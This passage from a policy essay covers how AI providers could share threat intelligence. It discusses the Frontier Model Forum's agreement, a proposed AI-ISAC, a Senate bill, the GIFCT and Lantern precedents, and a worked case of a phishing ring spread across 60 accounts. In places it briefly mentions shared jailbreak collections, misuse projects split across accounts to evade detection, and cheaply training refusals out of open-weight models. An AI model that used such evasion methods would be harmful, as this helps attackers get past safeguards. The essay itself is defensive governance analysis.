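Distillation through fraudulent accounts fits the second category. Fake dating profiles and covert political campaigns don't clearly fit any category, so the agreement leaves out much of the coordinated misuse that providers have reported.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the information members shared included collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. Members also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. The report doesn't give the number of exchanges or describe a case in which one exposed misuse. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a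 non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, had found that details of the agreement's implementation and use were "unclear", and they mostly still are.

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, names the forum's six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including better misuse detection, safety research and "threat actor profiling". None of the nine expressly covers banning a user, so members could reasonably disagree about whether the rules let them ban someone whose account appears in a profile.

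Public accounts of the work on distillation differ. Bloomberg Law, citing unnamed sources, reported that three members were sharing information to detect it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose writers advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject, argues that American companies are not working together to stop it. It quotes Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, who told Congress that competition law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. The most likely explanation is that members tell each other how to recognise a campaign and then act separately.

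The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* describes most of the information its members share as technical, but adds that "in limited circumstances" it may include personal data, such as online identifiers, information about prompts and model outputs, and timestamps or other details connected with suspected misuse. The forum cites legitimate interests as a possible legal basis in Europe. The notice gives no volumes, so outsiders can't tell how many users' data members have exchanged. It also doesn't set a fixed retention period or a standard of evidence that a member must meet before sharing someone's identifier.

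People can write to the forum to ask it to correct or delete their data, but most users have never heard of it. The forum may also refuse if it can't confirm that the data belongs to the person asking, which could easily happen if the record is a network address. The notice doesn't explain whether a correction would reach members that had already received the data.

### A government centre and a pending bill

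The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, or AI-ISAC. Companies in sectors such as finance, water and health care already use similar centres to warn each other about attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, the AI centre would be the first devoted to a technology instead of a sector. It would probably let AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government on them.

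In February 2026 Nick Andersen, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said that a draft plan for an AI information-sharing centre was circulating between departments, with no timetable. *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that officials were wary of duplicating what private groups already do. The centre does not seem to have opened by early December. The White House also set up an AI task force, and *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that Andersen's agency was missing from public discussions of it. On 12 November the task force discussed standards for how AI developers report incidents and share cybersecurity information, but adopted none, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026).

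Existing bodies would rather run the exchange themselves. IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's centre, argues for this in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. Both have an interest in that answer, though they are probably right about speed. The argument for a new centre is that the Frontier Model Forum has only six members, all of them large.

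Companies also want legal protection before they discuss threats. The Department of Homeland Security recently replaced the council where it discussed threats with industry, and dropped the old council's liability protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* criticises this gap.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July, would exempt AI companies from competition law when they share information in good faith and only to counter one of six kinds of risk. These include substantial help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, and distillation by entities controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea when it seriously threatens national security. Recipients would need internal controls to prevent other uses of the information,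 and a company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it qualified. The exemption would not cover boycotts or exchanges of price information.

The sponsors' announcement, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), compares the bill to CISA 2015, the cyber-threat sharing law, and names the Frontier Model Forum as a body that could coordinate exchanges. But unlike CISA 2015, the bill doesn't override the Stored Communications Act, so a provider would still need another legal basis to send a user's conversation to a competitor. It also lacks CISA 2015's requirement that companies remove irrelevant personal information before sharing, and has no rules on how long a recipient may keep personal data or whether users are told about the exchange. Congress could fix this by adding the removal requirement and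 a retention limit.

A draft AI bill backed by Representative Lori Trahan would extend CISA 2015 through fiscal 2035, according to ArcaMax, a news syndication site.

The most recent international promise, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is vaguer. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta did not sign, so the Paris Call doesn't commit all the forum's members.

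In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank possible improvements to AI security. The experts ranked information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. In testimony to the Senate, Toner (2026) recommended sharing threat intelligence as a response to distillation because it also helps against other threats.

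### Two exchanges between online platforms

Social media companies have exchanged warnings for much longer. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. It runs a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. Many of these are perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when someone crops or compresses a picture, so a platform can recognise an altered copy. A member that finds a recruitment video adds its hash, other members check their uploads against it, and each decides under its own rules what to do about a match. In 2020 the database covered roughly 300,000 distinct images and videos.

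GIFCT later became an independent non-profit. Member companies control its board, while governments and civil-society groups sit on an advisory committee. The database at first focused on groups on a United Nations sanctions list, mostly Islamist organisations, and GIFCT widened its criteria in 2021. That year the consultancy BSR published an assessment, commissioned by GIFCT, of GIFCT's effect on human rights.

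Critics object that outsiders can't inspect the database. Nobody can tell from a hash whether it represents propaganda or footage that an activist posted as evidence of a war crime. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, argues more broadly that platforms gain power over public speech without becoming more accountable for it when they pool their decisions about what to remove.

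The Tech Coalition, an industry association that works against online child abuse, launched Lantern in 2023. Lantern is meant to catch offenders who contact a child on one platform and then move the conversation to another, so that neither company sees the whole crime. Companies in Lantern share "signals", which can be email addresses, usernames, web links, hashes of abuse images or code words that offenders use. During the pilot, the storage company Mega shared links that helped Meta remove more than 10,000 accounts and pages.

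Lantern had about 770,000 signals by the end of 2023 and just over a million a year later. Participating companies reported acting against about 31,000 accounts in 2023 and roughly 100,000 in 2024. No one can tell from these totals how many of the account holders were innocent. The Tech Coalition runs the programme, screens applicants and tells members to treat a signal as a lead to investigate, not as proof. BSR assessed this programme too, again at the organisers' request. A commissioned assessment can improve the rules, but it can't replace an auditor with a right to examine individual cases.

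GIFCT's approach would help AI providers detect jailbreaks and scripted distillation prompts, because many accounts reuse them. It would do little to detect a divided project whose prompts are all different. To detect such a project, providers would have to exchange account identifiers, as Lantern does, and accept the greater risk to individuals. Their task would also be harder than that of Lantern's members, because a harmful request is harder to recognise than an abuse image.

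### Eight choices

An exchange could cover every breach of a provider's terms or only a short list of serious harms. Covering every breach would catch more, but each company's terms are different, so members would end up reporting people for things that other members allow. It would be better to start with phishing, malware and large-scale fraud, where reviewers can usually identify a victim. Biological research is more dangerous but also more ambiguous, so members should probably share methods there and name accounts only in exceptional cases. Distillation needs a separate channel because members profit from stopping it.

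*Membership.* A small group can build trust quickly and has fewer companies that could leak the data. But the forum's membership excludes SpaceX's AI business and every start-up, as Just Security points out. Opening the exchange to anyone who runs a model would be worse, because that would include the companies accused of distillation. Two levels of membership would solve most of these problems. Any legitimate provider could receive descriptions of methods, but only companies whose security and review procedures had passed inspection could receive identifiers. Cloud companies that resell models should also be eligible, since they often have better payment records.

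*What members share.* The table sets out four kinds of information in order of increasing risk to users.

| Kind of information | Example | Usefulness | Risk to innocent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | A description of how a group divides a phishing kit | Any provider can look for the same behaviour | Very low |
| Technical indicators | A file name or server address that recurs in an attack | Finds the same operation quickly until it changes tools | Low to medium, since people share servers and networks |
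| Account identifiers | A coded card number or email address | Links accounts held by the same actor | High, especially with stolen or shared cards |
| Content | Prompts and replies | Lets the recipient judge intent | Very high |

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies fighting distillation share account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, according to Just Security. Members could start by sharing the first two rows of the table and add identifiers once they had shown they could correct mistakes. They should almost never need to share the fourth row, because a provider that finds a match can read its own user's conversations.

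An automated flag, a reviewer's confirmation, or a ban could trigger sharing. Sharing earlier warns other firms sooner but spreads more false alarms. In the earlier example, sharing the flagged and linked accounts would have reported 920 accounts to competitors, 200 of them innocent. The required evidence should rise with each row of the table, as it does in Singapore's COSMIC, and providers should not share any identifier until a person has confirmed the misuse.

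A permanent list of identifiers would catch some offenders who wait before returning, but it would also accumulate errors. If members list 10,000 identifiers a year and 2% are wrong, an uncorrected permanent list would contain 1,000 wrong entries after five years. If entries expired after 12 months, the list would never contain more than about 200. France's register of suspicious bank accounts has a similar limit of 13 months. A member with new evidence could renew an entry, but renewing it just because another member had also listed it would be circular.

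A recipient could treat a match as grounds for a ban, as one factor in a risk score, or only as a reason to look at its own records. The last option is the slowest but by far the safest, and it keeps the recipient responsible for its decision. Members should not be allowed to use entries for marketing, pricing or training general models, or to pass them to business customers.

*Correction.* Under the forum's approach, users have to find out for themselves that they are listed and ask for a correction. An exchange could instead require providers to notify anyone they list, immediately in most cases and after a fixed delay if notice would ruin an investigation. Each entry would need a case number and a record of who received it, so that notice of a withdrawal could reach every recipient.

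*Oversight.* Members could supervise themselves, hire an auditor or give a regulator access, as in COSMIC. Self-supervision is cheap and protects trade secrets, but members have little reason to search for people they have wronged. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part triggers a duty to report incidents. In its slides for a government workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the forum states that it has no role in mandatory reporting. The concern about penalties is fair, but it doesn't justify refusing inspection. A data protection authority could check how members treat users, but be barred from punishing a member for a vulnerability that the member disclosed through the exchange. The exchange should also publish the number of entries, matches, bans and corrections it handles each year.

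### One ring of 60 accounts

Suppose a group is building a phishing kit to steal the passwords of hospital staff. It divides the work among 60 accounts, 35 at provider A and 25 at provider B. It uses some to write the fake login page, some to write the emails, and some to write the code that forwards stolen passwords. The group pays for the accounts with four cards. One was stolen from a freelance web designer, who used the same card to pay for her own account at B.

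Provider A's reviewers follow a flag to the group and find pieces of the kit in all 35 accounts. Provider A bans the accounts. The two providers then go through four stages.

| Stage | What is disclosed | Recipient | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning | A's description of the method, with no user data | All members | A reviewer has confirmed the misuse |
| 2. Match | Which of the four cards a member also has on file | A and the member with the match | Confirmed misuse in several accounts using each card, plus a second link, such as registration in batches |
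| 3. Question | Registration times, and an unusual folder name that recurs in the kit | B | B has found parts of a similar kit in its own accounts |
| 4. Report | Payment and network details, but no conversations | Police | Reviewers at each provider have found specific facts about the planned thefts |

At the second stage, B learns that three of the cards paid for 26 of its accounts, 25 belonging to the ring and one to the designer. The matching protocol keeps the fourth card hidden from B. Members without a match learn at most how many cards A entered.

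B's reviewers start with metadata and summaries, then open the flagged exchanges. They find recognisable parts of the kit in 18 accounts and what looks like ordinary web development in the other eight. B now has enough evidence of its own to ask A a specific question, and A replies with the folder name, which appears in seven of those eight accounts. In the United States, a folder name taken from a prompt may count as the content of a communication. CISA 2015 would still allow A to share it while that law is in force, because the kit is part of a cyberattack.

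The eighth account belongs to the designer. It doesn't contain the folder name, but she recently built a login page for a clinic. A tired reviewer sees a login page, a medical client and a card on the list, and bans her with the rest. B also enters the email addresses of the 26 banned accounts for matching. A third provider, C, finds that it has her address too and starts reviewing her work there.

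B tells her in its notice that it closed her account over suspected phishing and a link through a payment card, so she can answer the accusation. She sends a letter from her bank confirming the theft and points out that she opened the account two years before the fraud. A second reviewer, who doesn't know the first reviewer's reasons, finds no folder name and no batch registration, and restores the account.

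B then withdraws her entry under its case number. The exchange's log shows that C had a match, so C has to delete the entry, end its review and confirm within two days that it has done both. A marks the card as stolen and limits its entry for the card to the weeks when the ring used it, so her older payments no longer match. B restores her account within days, but staff at two companies have read some of her clients' work, and no correction can undo that. A rule that made C ban her automatically would have been worse, because she would then have had to persuade C, which had no evidence of its own against her, to reinstate her.

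### Objections

An exchange could become a blacklist that shuts people out of AI altogether. Dutch charities and mosques have been shut out of services because institutions became afraid of the same customers, and someone who needs AI for work could soon be in a similar position. Independent review, notice and expiry dates would prevent most unjustified exclusions, but they would not help someone whom six providers had each correctly identified as a fraudster. Providers could end most bans on such people after a set period or offer them restricted access, for example without the ability to write or run code. A permanent ban from every leading model should require something much more serious than a bulk registration scheme.

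Members could also use the exchange against competitors. A start-up that runs thousands of automated prompts to compare models can look much like a company that is copying them. If a member lists it, five other suppliers may become suspicious at once. The pending bill's ban on boycotts would help only after the damage was done, and a start-up might not survive the lawsuit. Members should therefore have to show evidence of deception, such as false identities, and never heavy use alone, before they list a business. Staff who handle entries should not work in sales or product development, and an outside reviewer should approve any entry about another AI company. These rules would keep some companies that really are copying models off the list for longer, which is an acceptable trade-off.

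Government access is harder to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum's notice permits disclosure in response to valid legal process, and also when the forum considers it necessary to protect anyone's rights or property. A central list would be convenient for investigators, who otherwise have to approach each company. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts what communications services can voluntarily give the government, but an industry association that receives their records may not count as such a service. If it doesn't, the association could hand over data that the Act bars its members from volunteering.

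The best protection is for the exchange to hold almost no data that it could hand over. Private matching lets members keep their own lists, so the exchange needs only case numbers and a log. Its rules could require a court order for anything else, except in an emergency, and require it to publish the number of requests it receives. An AI-ISAC designed to brief the government would need stricter limits from the start, and should receive methods and technical indicators but no account identifiers.

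Finally, some offenders will certainly move to companies outside the exchange or to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching. Safeguards around a hosted model do not apply to a downloaded copy, and users can cheaply train away its refusals. An exchange can still delay these offenders. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Just Security. During those months, a group that needs the strongest model has to use a provider that can ban it, and defenders can repair the weaknesses the new model can find. This benefit is shrinking, since the estimated gap was six to ten months in 2025. Sharing identifiers is therefore much easier to justify for stopping attacks that need the newest models than for catching people whose projects would work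 just as well with a model running on a laptop.
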